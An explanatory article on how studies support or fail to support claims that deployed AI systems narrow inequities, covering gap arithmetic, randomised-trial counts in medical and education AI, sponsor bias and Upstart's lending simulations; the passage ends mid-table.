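# Study designs behind claims that deployed AI systems reduce inequity

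## What a claim that AI reduced an inequity has to show

Companies, hospitals, schools and governments often say that artificial intelligence (AI) systems already in use help underserved groups or narrow the gaps between those groups and everyone else. An underserved group gets less of a service than others do, or worse results from it, because of income, race, language, place or similar circumstances. A gap is the difference in an outcome between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, normally measured in percentage points. The studies behind these claims range from calculations on old records to randomised trials, and they differ greatly in what they can establish.

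*Concepts and principles for tackling social inequities in health*, a 2006 paper by Whitehead and Dahlgren for the European office of the World Health Organization, uses "inequity" only for differences that are systematic, socially produced and unfair. If poor families' children die at twice the rate of rich families' children, that is an inequity. Few people would use the word for the fact that older people are sicker than younger people.

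### Reach, benefit and narrowing

Suppose a school district buys an AI reading tutor. The district might say that the tutor reaches low-income pupils, meaning that they have accounts and use them. It might say that the tutor benefits these pupils, meaning that they read better than they would have without it. Or it might say that the tutor narrowed the gap, meaning that the difference in reading ability between low-income pupils and their richer classmates is smaller than it would have been without the tutor. Any of these claims can be described as "AI is helping to close the gap", so it is easy to give evidence for one while claiming another.

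Each statement needs different evidence. Login records can support the statement about reach. The statement about benefit needs an estimate of how well low-income pupils would have read without the tutor, and the statement about narrowing needs that estimate for richer pupils too. Low-income pupils can use a tutor without learning from it, or learn from it while their richer classmates learn more. A gap can also narrow without anyone in the disadvantaged group being better off.

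Poorer people tend to be in worse health and so need more care. Whitehead and Dahlgren therefore argue that equal use of a health service across income groups is more probably a sign of inequity than of fairness. So an AI system that serves rich and poor patients at the same rate may still serve the poor ones less than they need.

A claim of benefit is worth making in its own right. Some health policies aim only to improve the health of poor people, and by that standard any improvement is a success, even if the gap between rich and poor grows. Whitehead and Dahlgren treat such improvement as an essential first step and narrowing the gap as a more ambitious second one. The problem arises only when evidence of improvement is used to claim that the gap has narrowed.

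### Counterfactuals, confounding and randomisation

Benefit and narrowing both depend on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the AI system. An experiment with school milk illustrates why this is hard to establish. In 1930, researchers in Lanarkshire, Scotland, wanted to learn whether a regular supply of milk makes schoolchildren grow faster. Senn (2022), in *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment*, recounts that they planned to include some 20,000 children in 67 schools, and that half the children would get milk for four months.

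For a child who drank the milk, the counterfactual is how much that child would have grown over the same four months without it. Nobody can observe this, so researchers estimate it from the growth of the children who got no milk. The estimate is good only if those children resemble the milk drinkers in everything else that affects growth.

The schools picked the milk drinkers by ballot or alphabetical order, which should have produced similar groups. But where one group seemed to have too many well-fed or ill-nourished children, the schools swapped some of them for others. As a result, the children without milk started the experiment about three months' growth ahead in weight and four months' ahead in height. William Sealy Gosset, the statistician who published as "Student", suspected that teachers had unconsciously picked the needier children for the milk. If so, need affected who got the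 milk and could also have affected how fast they grew. This is called confounding, where the compared groups differ in something other than the thing under study that also affects the outcome. Milk would look less effective than it was if the needier children were growing slowly for other reasons, and more effective if they were catching up anyway. The final measurements alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

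Randomisation deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the milk, and by keeping to those assignments afterwards. The two groups will still differ a little by chance, but these differences do not systematically favour either group, they shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be. Randomisation also deals with confounders that nobody thought to measure, which adjustment cannot do.

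Gosset noticed that the older boys weighed less at the end of the four months than the general pattern of growth predicted. He thought the most likely reason was that they wore about a pound more clothing in February than in June. Comparing the milk drinkers with their own earlier weights would include this error, but comparing them with children who got no milk cancels it, because both groups would shed about the same weight of clothing.

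### The arithmetic of a gap

Write A for the average outcome of the advantaged group without the AI system and D for that of the disadvantaged group, with higher numbers better. The gap is A − D. Now let the system raise the advantaged group's average by T_A and the disadvantaged group's by T_D. The new gap is

(A + T_A) − (D + T_D) = (A − D) + (T_A − T_D).

So the gap changes by T_A minus T_D, and it narrows only if T_D is larger than T_A. A study that estimates only T_D, however well, cannot show whether the gap narrowed. In the three invented cases below for the reading tutor, the outcome is the share of pupils who pass a test, and the first number in each pair is the counterfactual.

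| Case | Advantaged pupils | Disadvantaged pupils | T_A | T_D | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain, the advantaged more | 70% → 80% | 50% → 55% | +10 | +5 | 20 → 25 |
| Both gain, the disadvantaged more | 70% → 75% | 50% → 60% | +5 | +10 | 20 → 15 |
| Only the advantaged change, for the worse | 70% → 62% | 50% → 50% | −8 | 0 | 20 → 12 |

In the top row, a district could truthfully report that the tutor raised low-income pupils' pass rate by five points, even though the gap grew. The programme in the bottom row has the smallest final gap of the three but is plainly the worst, since it helped nobody. Whitehead and Dahlgren make the same point with infant deaths: if more rich babies died and the death rate of poor babies stayed the same, the gap would narrow, but everyone would call it a tragedy. They write that levelling down "is not an option". A claim of reduced inequity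 therefore has to show both that T_D is positive and that it exceeds T_A.

The pattern in the first row occurs in practice. *The rhetoric and reality of gap closing* (2005) describes many programmes for young people that widen existing gaps when they are open to everyone, because the advantaged gain more. *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, by Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues, examined 12 systematic reviews and found some evidence that mass-media campaigns against smoking and workplace smoking bans widened inequalities. By contrast, one study found that free folic acid supplements narrowed the difference in intake between income groups. Higher tobacco prices narrowed the gap in smoking by income and occupation but, in some of the same evidence, widened it by education. Whether an intervention appears to narrow a gap can therefore depend on how a study groups people.

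Lorenc and colleagues caution that a larger effect in one group widens an inequality only if the other group was no better off to begin with. The starting levels A and D therefore matter as well as the effects. For example, several ethnic minorities in the UK smoke less than white people do, so a campaign that worked better on white smokers would not create an inequality at the minorities' expense.

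T_A and T_D are averages over whole groups, including people who never touched the system. That makes them depend on more than how well the system works. Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, split a treatment's contribution to a gap into three parts, which in the present notation come out as

T_A − T_D = e_D(p_A − p_D) + p_A(e_A − e_D) + (c_A − c_D).

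Here p is the share of a group that uses the system, and e is the average effect the system would have if the whole group used it. The last term, c, is the covariance between using the system and gaining from it, which is positive when the people who would gain most are the most likely to use it.

Suppose the tutor would add 10 points to the average test score in either group, 60% of richer pupils and 30% of poorer pupils use it, and use is random within each group. Then T_A is 6, T_D is 3, and the gap grows by 3 points although the tutor works equally well for both. The gap can also grow through the covariance term, which Yu and Elwert say earlier decompositions left out. Suppose instead that half the pupils in each group use the tutor, and that half of each group would gain 20 points from it while the rest would gain nothing. If richer families can work out which children would benefit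 and poorer families cannot, T_A is 10 and T_D is 5, so the gap grows although use and average effectiveness are equal. The remedy would be more accounts for poorer pupils in the first case and better information about who benefits in the second.

Claims can also differ in the counterfactual they use. *The Gap-Closing Estimand* (Lundberg, 2024) studies how far a gap would close if somebody equalised a treatment, such as access to college. That is a legitimate causal question, but how far a gap would close if every pupil had an AI tutor is different from how far it closed with the tutor as pupils actually used it. The first step in Lundberg (2025), which is about segregation, is to specify the rule that would assign people to positions in the counterfactual world. Claims about AI would benefit from the same step.

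Narrowing a gap between groups is harder than producing a benefit, and also harder to measure. In a randomised trial split evenly between two population groups with similar variation in outcomes, the standard error (the usual measure of statistical uncertainty) of the difference between the two groups' effects is twice that of the overall effect. The trial would need four times as many participants to estimate that difference as precisely as the overall effect.

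### Percentage points and ratios

So far the gap has been measured as a difference. It is also commonly measured as a ratio, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose that 40% of disadvantaged pupils and 20% of advantaged pupils fail a test without the tutor, and that 20% and 8% fail with it. The difference falls from 20 percentage points to 12, but the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5. It would be correct to report either that the tutor cut the gap by 40% or that disadvantaged pupils went from being twice as likely to fail as advantaged pupils to two and a half times as likely.

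If we count passes instead of failures, the rates go from 80% against 60% to 92% against 80%. The percentage-point gaps are the same as when we count failures, but the ratio now falls from 1.33 to 1.15 instead of rising. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* accordingly advises decision-makers who compare relative inequality in two counterfactual situations to define the health state the same way in both.

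The difference and the ratio between two groups' rates can move in opposite directions. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) compared death rates from prostate cancer among Black and white men in the United States from 1990 to 2005. The difference fell from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000, while the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38. The rate fell by 24 per 100,000 (30.8%) among Black men and by 13 per 100,000 (36.4%) among white men. Among American men, the difference in obesity between the less and more educated grew from 5.2 to 7 percentage points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, while the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41.

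The ratio and the difference between two groups can move in opposite directions, as Barros and Victora (2013) show in *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to inequalities in maternal, newborn and child health. In their example, coverage of a health service starts at 40% among richer families and 20% among poorer families, then rises to 80% among the richer families. If the poorer families end above 60%, the difference and the ratio both fall. If they end below 40%, both rise. Anywhere in between, the ratio falls and the difference grows. When the outcome is harmful and declining, such as deaths, the difference falls and the ratio grows in the in-between zone.

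Harper and colleagues think that arithmetic cannot settle whether to use the ratio or the difference, because each choice carries a value judgement. Reporting only the ratio implicitly treats equality as what matters, regardless of how many people die. They imagine death rates from prostate cancer dropping to 2.2 per 100,000 for Black men and 1.0 for white men. The disease would have almost vanished, yet the ratio would be slightly above its 1990 level. When the rate in the denominator is small, a tiny change in it also moves the ratio a lot. The concern about using the difference is that a fall in it is too easy a test. *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education in Scotland and England & Wales compare?* reports an argument by the epidemiologist Johan Mackenbach and colleagues that a smaller difference should count as success because relative gaps are harder to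 reduce when health is improving. It then points out that relative inequalities in mortality have improved in Great Britain and the USA on some measures.

Whether a report shows the difference or the ratio between two groups affects how readers judge inequality. In *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, Harper, King and Young (2013) showed 40 university students the death rates of two populations before and after a fictional health programme. Each student was also randomly assigned to see a graph of either the difference or the ratio. Where the difference had fallen and the ratio had risen, 70% of judgements in the ratio group were that inequality had increased, against 25% in the difference group, although both groups saw the same death rates. The study was small and used invented diseases, but the effect was large.

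Barros and Victora recommend reporting at least one absolute and one relative measure. They also insist on distinguishing percentage points from per cent. Coverage of 70% is 20 percentage points higher than coverage of 50%, and 40% higher in relative terms. For claims about AI, the simplest safeguard is probably to publish four numbers: the outcome for each group with the system and the estimated outcome for each group without it. Readers can calculate both kinds of measure from these.

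### The designs

Researchers have several ways of estimating the outcome without the system, and some kinds of evidence make no attempt at it. Where the researchers did not let chance decide who got the system, the study is observational, and confounding is a live possibility. The main designs compare the following:

- Modelling studies, or simulations, run an algorithm on existing records and compare what it would have done with what people did. Nobody gets different treatment.
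- Adoption data compare how many people or places in each group use a system, without measuring what it does for them.
- Before-and-after records compare a service's results since the system arrived with its own earlier results.
- Usage comparisons set people who used a tool a lot against people who used it little.
- Site comparisons set places that adopted a system against places that did not. The difference-in-differences version takes the change over time at the adopting sites and subtracts the change over the same time at the others.
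- Randomised trials compare people whom chance assigned to get the system with people whom chance assigned to go without. In a cluster-randomised trial, chance assigns whole clinicians, schools or clinics.

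## How much of the evidence is randomised, and who pays for it

Randomised trials are a small part of the research on AI and inequity in every review that has counted them. These counts need care because each review team used its own inclusion criteria. None of the teams set out to count the studies behind claims that a deployed AI system had reduced an inequity.

### Algorithms and racial disparities in health care

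The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) paid for the review *Impact of healthcare algorithms on racial and ethnic disparities in health* (2023). The reviewers asked whether algorithms widen or narrow racial and ethnic disparities in access to care, quality of care and health, and whether attempts to remove racial bias from algorithms work. They searched for studies from January 2011 to February 2023 because experts had advised them that older papers were unlikely to reflect current algorithms. They kept 58 studies from about 11,500 records, and one was a randomised trial.

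The same team later extended the search to the end of September 2023, bringing the total to 63 studies. Of these, 51 were modelling studies, 5 were before-and-after studies and 6 were other observational studies. There was still only one randomised trial. In the modelling studies, about four out of five of the total, the algorithm did not change anyone's care.

AHRQ's reviewers found some algorithms that may have reduced disparities, such as the revised US rules for allocating donor kidneys, and others that may perpetuate or worsen them, such as the equations doctors use to estimate kidney function. The kidney rules rank people on a waiting list, and the equations turn a few measurements into one number. Neither is machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from data. Anyone who cites this review to show that AI narrows gaps is therefore relying partly on a change to waiting-list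 rules.

The 63 include studies of harm, and many are about how to repair a biased algorithm, so one in 63 is also not the proportion of claims of reduced inequity that have been tested in a trial. The reviewers noted that most repairs improved something close to the algorithm, such as calibration (how well predicted risks match what then happens). It was harder to infer whether disparities in care or health changed as a result.

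### Randomised trials of clinical AI

Another approach is to start with the randomised trials and check how many include information about underserved groups. For *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022) searched seven databases from their beginnings to 15 October 2021 and found 41 trials in which at least one group of patients received care involving AI or machine learning. Only 11 of the trials reported participants' race and ethnicity, and all 11 were among the 15 conducted in the United States.

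Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, used narrower inclusion criteria. They excluded simple risk scores, such as those from logistic regression, and kept only trials in which the system influenced how clinicians managed real patients. Their search, covering January 2018 to 14 November 2023, found 86 trials, of which 22 reported race or ethnicity. Eighteen of the 22 were American, and the other four, from China and South Korea, each recorded a single ethnicity. The later review had about twice as many trials as the earlier one, but the share with any information on race was almost the same (26%, compared with 27%). Neither review gives a figure for income.

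Even these trials mostly report who took part, not what the system did for each group, and most are too small to show that. The median trial in the count by Plana and colleagues had 294 participants. Among trials where they could determine it, the median share from groups that the US National Institutes of Health classes as underrepresented was 21%. A trial with those numbers would have about 31 underrepresented patients with the AI system and 31 without. If the outcome occurs in about half of patients, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap between underrepresented and other patients would extend about 28 percentage points either way, so the trial could detect only a very large change.

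Trials are especially scarce in primary care, where many people have their first contact with a health service. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, searched up to 30 November 2024 and found 19 published trials, 11 with a positive main result. The median trial had 335 participants, so the same problem arises.

### Devices on the American market

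The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, and several teams have reviewed the documents behind it. Most of the devices are for radiology. About 97% reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a clinical trial, which partly explains why the counts that follow are low.

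*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. The FDA's documents described a clinical study for 505 of them. At least 12 of those studies were randomised, but the documents did not give the design of 259. If those 259 had the same mix of designs as the rest, about 25 studies would be randomised, which is still under 3% of the 903 devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found randomised data for 6 of the 691 devices listed up to July 2023.

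*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent and starkest count, which runs to 5 December 2025. The team could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered clinical trial, and in 3 cases the trial's main outcome was something like death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the registered studies were observational, not randomised. The title is slightly stronger than the method can support, because the team found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summary documents and publications through automated searches for device names. Both methods could miss a trial that a hospital began after authorisation and wrote up without the product's name.

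The table shows how often each team found information on race or ethnicity, and what sort of information it was.

| Reviewers | What they counted | Total | With race or ethnicity | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plana and colleagues | Randomised trials of medical AI, to October 2021 | 41 | 11 (27%) | Who took part |
| Han and colleagues | Randomised trials of AI in patient care, 2018 to November 2023 | 86 | 22 (26%) | Who took part |
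| Lin and colleagues | FDA-cleared AI devices, to July 2023 | 691 | 17 (2.5%) | Performance by group |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | Registered trials of FDA-authorised AI devices, to December 2025 | 34 | 3 (9%) | Subgroup analysis |

*Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review article, cites a study of 692 authorised devices in which 3.6% of the summary documents reported race or ethnicity and 0.9% reported socioeconomic status. There are some signs of improvement. Of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 26 (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity in their summaries, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Lin and colleagues found that 19% of devices cleared in or after 2021 came with some comparison of performance across demographic groups, up from 2.5% before. But a device can be equally accurate for everyone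 and still leave a health gap unchanged, so better reporting doesn't show that these devices reduce inequity.

### Schools

Researchers at Stanford University keep a repository of papers on AI that are relevant to schools. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the repository held 818 papers in October 2025, of which 20 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of the rest were descriptive studies or technical papers about building and testing systems. In the November 2026 update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, which covers papers published up to the end of June, 52 of 1,686 papers (about 3%) met the same standard.

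The Stanford team first had a language model sort the papers against the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's register of education research. At least two researchers then checked the papers behind the findings. The second round covered 868 new papers, of which 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments (studies with a comparison group but no random assignment). The researchers read 97 papers and kept 32. About nine in ten of the 52 papers that passed the filter are randomised trials, mostly because the filter excludes most other designs. The March review also left out the rule-based tutoring programs that came before today's language models. The Stanford and AHRQ totals aren't directly comparable, because AHRQ's health reviewers defined "algorithm" very broadly and the Stanford team defined "AI" fairly narrowly.

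Walker and colleagues say that the new papers provide "little new evidence" on whether AI reduces or reinforces educational inequities. They don't count the papers that report effects by disadvantage, but they summarise the main findings of all 52 in a sentence or two each. About half a dozen of the summaries compare stronger with weaker learners, and the results are mixed. Smart glasses that showed American teachers which pupils were struggling narrowed the gap between pupils of different prior attainment, while unrestricted chatbot access widened it among students learning to program. None of the 52 summaries mentions a difference by income, race or home language. The full papers may well report such differences, so this count of zero is also a minimum.

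Small samples also limit this evidence. Of the 28 new studies of tools for students, 17 had fewer than 200 participants, and most took place in universities. Some larger trials cannot show that a gap narrowed because they include no advantaged pupils. One randomised trial in the March review, of an AI assistant for human tutors, took place entirely in Title I schools, which get federal money because many of their pupils are poor.

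### Who pays

The share of this research that developers pay for depends largely on which trials are counted. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues could link to an authorised device. This is roughly what one would expect, because they found the trials through documents that companies had submitted to a regulator. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a 2026 review of 31 randomised trials, academic institutions funded 14 trials, industry funded 7, and 5 had mixed funding. The rest had a public-private funder, no funding or no disclosed funder.

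Han and colleagues counted who built the systems, not who paid for the trials. Industry developed the AI in 47 of the 86 trials, and academic groups in 35. Four organisations ran 24 of the 37 gastroenterology trials, in which the AI typically helps a doctor spot growths during a colonoscopy. Three of the four are companies (Wision AI, Medtronic and Fujifilm). There seems to be no comparable count for AI in schools, though at least two of Stanford's 52 papers have a Google team among their authors.

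In medicine, a *BMJ* review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), already covered 30 studies of drug-company funding. The standard reference is now Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which pools 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funders. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have results that favoured the product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions. If 60 of every 100 studies with other funders had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their own results.

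The Cochrane reviewers found that sponsored and independent studies did about equally well on the usual checks, such as how the researchers randomised and how many participants they lost, and that sponsored studies were better at blinding. They concluded that the standard tools for assessing bias cannot explain the difference in results.

A more innocent explanation is that companies mostly pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 89% of 409 highly cited trials with industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, but companies choose what to test, and favourable trials probably attract more citations. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) address this objection better in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, because they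 compare studies of the same education programme. Using data from the What Works Clearinghouse, they found that the average effect was 1.7 times larger when the developer had conducted or paid for the study. Differences in product quality cannot explain this, but developers may give more help to the schools in their own studies, and the researchers say that the evidence on causes is not clear.

All of this evidence concerns drugs, conventional devices and school programmes, and most of it predates the current generation of AI. Han and colleagues report that 70 of their 86 AI trials (81%) had a favourable main result, and they consider publication bias likely. But they don't break the figure down by funder, so it can't show whether sponsorship affects results.

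### How a sponsor can shape a result without falsifying anything

The choice of comparator is probably the easiest of a sponsor's decisions to overlook. Two small trials in Stanford's collection show how much it can affect the result. Taneja and colleagues (2026) had 124 people with a biology background study cell division with an AI tutor that used text and images, an AI tutor that used only text, or an ordinary textbook search. People with the illustrated tutor scored higher than people with the text-only one, but not higher than people with the textbook search. Rotter and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to decide when university students in Spain could consult a chatbot. These students did better than students with unlimited access, but not significantly better than students with no chatbot. Both teams reported both comparisons. A company that had run only the favourable one could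 have advertised an accurate result that misled readers about the product's benefit.

Studies of underserved groups often compare an AI system with no service, which makes almost any intervention look good. Testing whether an AI tutor helps poor pupils more than spending the same money on human tutors is much harder to pass, and sponsors have little reason to choose that test.

Results also depend on which outcome a trial measures. In a trial with 6,997 American pupils, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that an AI maths tutor, under one way of pacing the lessons, raised correct answers on one item that pupils had practised but did not improve the broader measure of learning. In education generally, effects tend to be larger on tests that come from someone with a stake in the programme. In medicine, 28 of the 34 trials counted by Abulibdeh and colleagues used accuracy or another stand-in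 for health as their main outcome. Gaps can also be measured as a difference or a ratio, and anyone who chooses between them after seeing the data can often choose the one that gives the result they want.

Sponsors also choose where a trial happens and who can join it. Han's team found that 54 of their 86 trials took place at a single centre. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* puts the share at 83% among registered trials of health AI from 2010 to 2023. A company has good reason to prefer a hospital with good computers and enthusiastic staff, but if the clinics that later adopt the system have neither, the trial's result will not apply to them. This error, called site selection bias, matters more than usual for claims about underserved groups, because the places that serve them often have fewer resources.

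Eligibility rules can also change the mix of people studied. The trials of FDA-authorised devices often excluded people who did not speak English. A writer for Kappan, an education magazine, says researchers may leave out pupils who are unlikely to benefit. The average effect among the remaining people can be correct without showing the effect on the group in the headline.

Wolf and colleagues found signs that developers withhold disappointing results more often than independent researchers do. An independent researcher usually has to report to a government or foundation whatever the result, while a developer who commissioned a study can leave it unpublished. Withholding results can greatly distort the evidence. If a company tries a useless system in 20 school districts and tests each result at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one district shows a statistically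 significant gain, and the company can publish only that one. The same arithmetic applies within a single study if someone looks at 20 groups of pupils and reports only the one that gained.

These choices could explain why the standard bias checks found so little wrong with sponsored studies. A trial can be perfectly randomised and still use a weak comparator at a hand-picked site. For this reason, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends that authors disclose conflicts of interest. It says readers should consider these conflicts when judging the comparator, the eligibility criteria and selective reporting. It adds that a conflict of interest implies a risk of influence but is not evidence of wrongdoing.

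### The case for developers' studies

Developers can fairly reply that if they did not do this research, hardly anyone would. They have the money, hold the usage records, know which version of the system was running when, and can often switch a feature on for a random half of users at little cost. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for an industry-funded late-stage trial, against a mean of about £1.3 million for trials that the UK's public health research funder supports. Most of these are not software trials, which can be much cheaper, but even £1.3 million is a lot for a school district that wants to know whether its reading tutor works.

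A developer-funded randomised trial with a public protocol is probably better evidence than an independent study with a badly matched comparison group, because bias of the size the Cochrane reviewers found is often smaller than the bias confounding can produce. Academic institutions, rather than companies, paid for the largest share of the cardiovascular trials.

The reply is weaker as an account of why there are so few trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to run them, because investors reward FDA clearance more than evidence of benefit and insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not such evidence exists. Independent researchers can't easily fill the gap without access to the systems. Of the 19 primary care trials that Zhong and colleagues examined, only 3 stated whether and how outsiders could get access to the AI or its code. To some extent,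 then, developers are the only party with the data because they haven't given others access. A company can also pay for a study and supply the records while someone else chooses the comparator, the outcome and the sites.

### What nobody seems to have counted

No review appears to have collected announcements by companies, hospitals, school systems and governments that their AI had reduced an inequity, and then traced each one to a study. The closest is *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a narrative synthesis from May 2026. It concludes that studies which directly measured a reduction in disparities "remained limited", and it does not estimate AI's overall effect on them. A single author did most of the screening, and most of the evidence came from the United States and other rich countries. An earlier review, *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the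 lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, includes 20 empirical studies, but they are about detecting bias in algorithms, reducing that bias or using machine learning to find disparities, not about what happened to a gap after a system was put to use.

The share of claims that deployed AI systems reduce inequity that are backed by a randomised trial is unknown, and the one trial among AHRQ's 63 studies is a poor guide to it. The share could be higher, because trials have multiplied since the AHRQ team and Han's team stopped searching in 2023. It could also be lower, because reviews count only claims that have been studied, and many announcements may have no evidence except sign-up figures.

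## Simulations of what an algorithm would have done

Modelling studies made up about four in five of the studies in AHRQ's review, and their claims about equity come from replaying past decisions. Suppose a lender has the records of last year's 10,000 loan applications. An analyst applies both the old rule and the new model to each application and records whom each approves. The analyst holds something equal between the two, such as the number of loans or the lender's expected losses, because approving everybody would raise approvals in every group. Counting each group's approvals under the old rule and the new model then gives the four numbers needed for a claim about the gap between two groups.

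A group's gain is the number of its applicants who pass only under the new model minus the number who pass only under the old rule, so a group can gain overall while some of its members lose. The simulation applies both rules to the same people, which removes confounding in the ordinary sense. It remains uncertain whether anyone would really have used the old rule, and what would have happened to people after the decision.

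### Upstart's comparison

Upstart, an American company, runs an online platform for personal loans. Its machine-learning model uses facts that credit scores ignore, such as an applicant's education and job history. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, gave Upstart the Bureau's first "no-action letter", which shielded the company from certain discrimination charges over the model. In return, Upstart had to send the Bureau comparisons between its model and a more traditional one. The Bureau published the highlights in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*, a post by Ficklin and Watkins (2019).

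According to the post, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, at an average interest rate 16% lower. Approval rates rose 23–29% in every race, ethnicity and sex group that Upstart tested, and average interest rates fell 15–17%. People with credit scores from 620 to 660 were approved about twice as often. Approvals rose 32% among applicants under 25 and 13% among those with incomes below $50,000.

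Upstart ran these simulations itself, and the Bureau did not replicate them. The traditional model was hypothetical and used ordinary application and credit-file variables without machine learning. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) describes a baseline that Upstart developed with the Bureau for these regulatory reports. It is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, on more than 1,400 credit-report variables plus income and loan amount. Carmichael worked for Upstart, which supplied the data.

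The CFPB ended the arrangement in 2022 at Upstart's request. The company wanted to add many new variables to its model, and the CFPB wanted time to review them. In the termination order, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the CFPB warned that people might misread the letter as a finding that the model complied with the law. It wrote that it "has not endorsed Upstart's model" and had not done the analysis needed to judge it.

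The 2019 figures support a claim of wider access, but they are weak evidence about gaps. The post does not show which racial group gained 23% and which gained 29%. In the most favourable case, Black applicants' approval rate rose by 29% and white applicants' by 23%. Even then, if the traditional model approved 30% of Black and 40% of white applicants, Upstart's would approve 38.7% and 49.2%, and the gap would grow from 10 points to 10.5. Within the published range, the gap in points can shrink only if the traditional model already approved Black applicants at more than about 79% of the white rate.

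The figures point towards a wider gap in approvals between income groups. If approvals rose by 27% overall and by 13% for people earning under $50,000, they must have risen by more than 27% for everyone else. Poorer applicants were better off than under the traditional model, but richer applicants gained at least twice as much in relative terms.

### What the independent monitor found and left disputed

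In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart and similar lenders might charge graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but then agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as a neutral monitor. The firm and its statistical consultants issued four public reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

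The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants, and treated a ratio below 0.90 as reason to search for a fairer model. In Relman Colfax's second report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90. Interest rates also differed between groups, but not by enough to cross the monitor's threshold. The monitor did not adjust for creditworthiness, reasoning that ordinary credit criteria can themselves cause a disparity that a different model would avoid. It stressed that the finding was not evidence of a legal violation and that such disparities are common in credit models. It found no evidence that individual variables were proxies for race, but could not rule out that combinations of variables inside the model were.

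Upstart's figures and the monitor's finding are compatible because they use different comparisons. Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical older one, and the monitor compared Black with white applicants under Upstart's own model. A model can approve more Black applicants than its predecessor would and still approve them at less than 90% of the white rate. The monitor did not test whether the gap was narrower than it would have been under a traditional model. Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge" in a press statement, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

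The monitor then used simulation to look for a fairer model. Its consultants trained many versions with different combinations of variables, and Relman Colfax's third report (2022) highlights one, called Model 2. It raised Black applicants' approval ratio, but its error score was 4.8 points worse than that of Upstart's model. The monitor treated differences of up to 10 points as within the normal uncertainty about how Upstart's model would perform. The two models were practically identical at predicting default alone. The simulation also suggested that 3.7% more applicants would accept loans and that lenders' and investors' expected profit would fall by about 3.6%, assuming Upstart's existing model was exactly right about risk. Upstart had updated its model before the analysis finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2.

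The dispute was over how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a fairer model. Upstart compared the accuracy of the two models directly, so a small but statistically detectable loss could rule out the fairer one. The monitor asked only whether the fairer model's accuracy fell within the range the existing model might achieve. Upstart argued that its business depends on outside lenders and investors who care a great deal about accurate predictions. In its final report (2024), Relman Colfax conceded that a court might accept Upstart's approach, but warned that lenders would then rarely adopt less discriminatory models. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It also said it had developed a better method of reducing disparities, but would apply it only where the approval ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not validate this method. The monitoring ended without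 agreement on the accuracy standard.

### The developer picks the baseline

The gain in a simulation is the difference between the results of two rules, so a developer can make it larger by choosing a weaker baseline, without improving its product. Suppose a new model approves 60% of advantaged applicants and 50% of disadvantaged ones. The invented figures below compare it with a strong baseline, which uses everything in the credit file, and a weak one, which uses only the credit score.

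| Rule | Advantaged approved | Disadvantaged approved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
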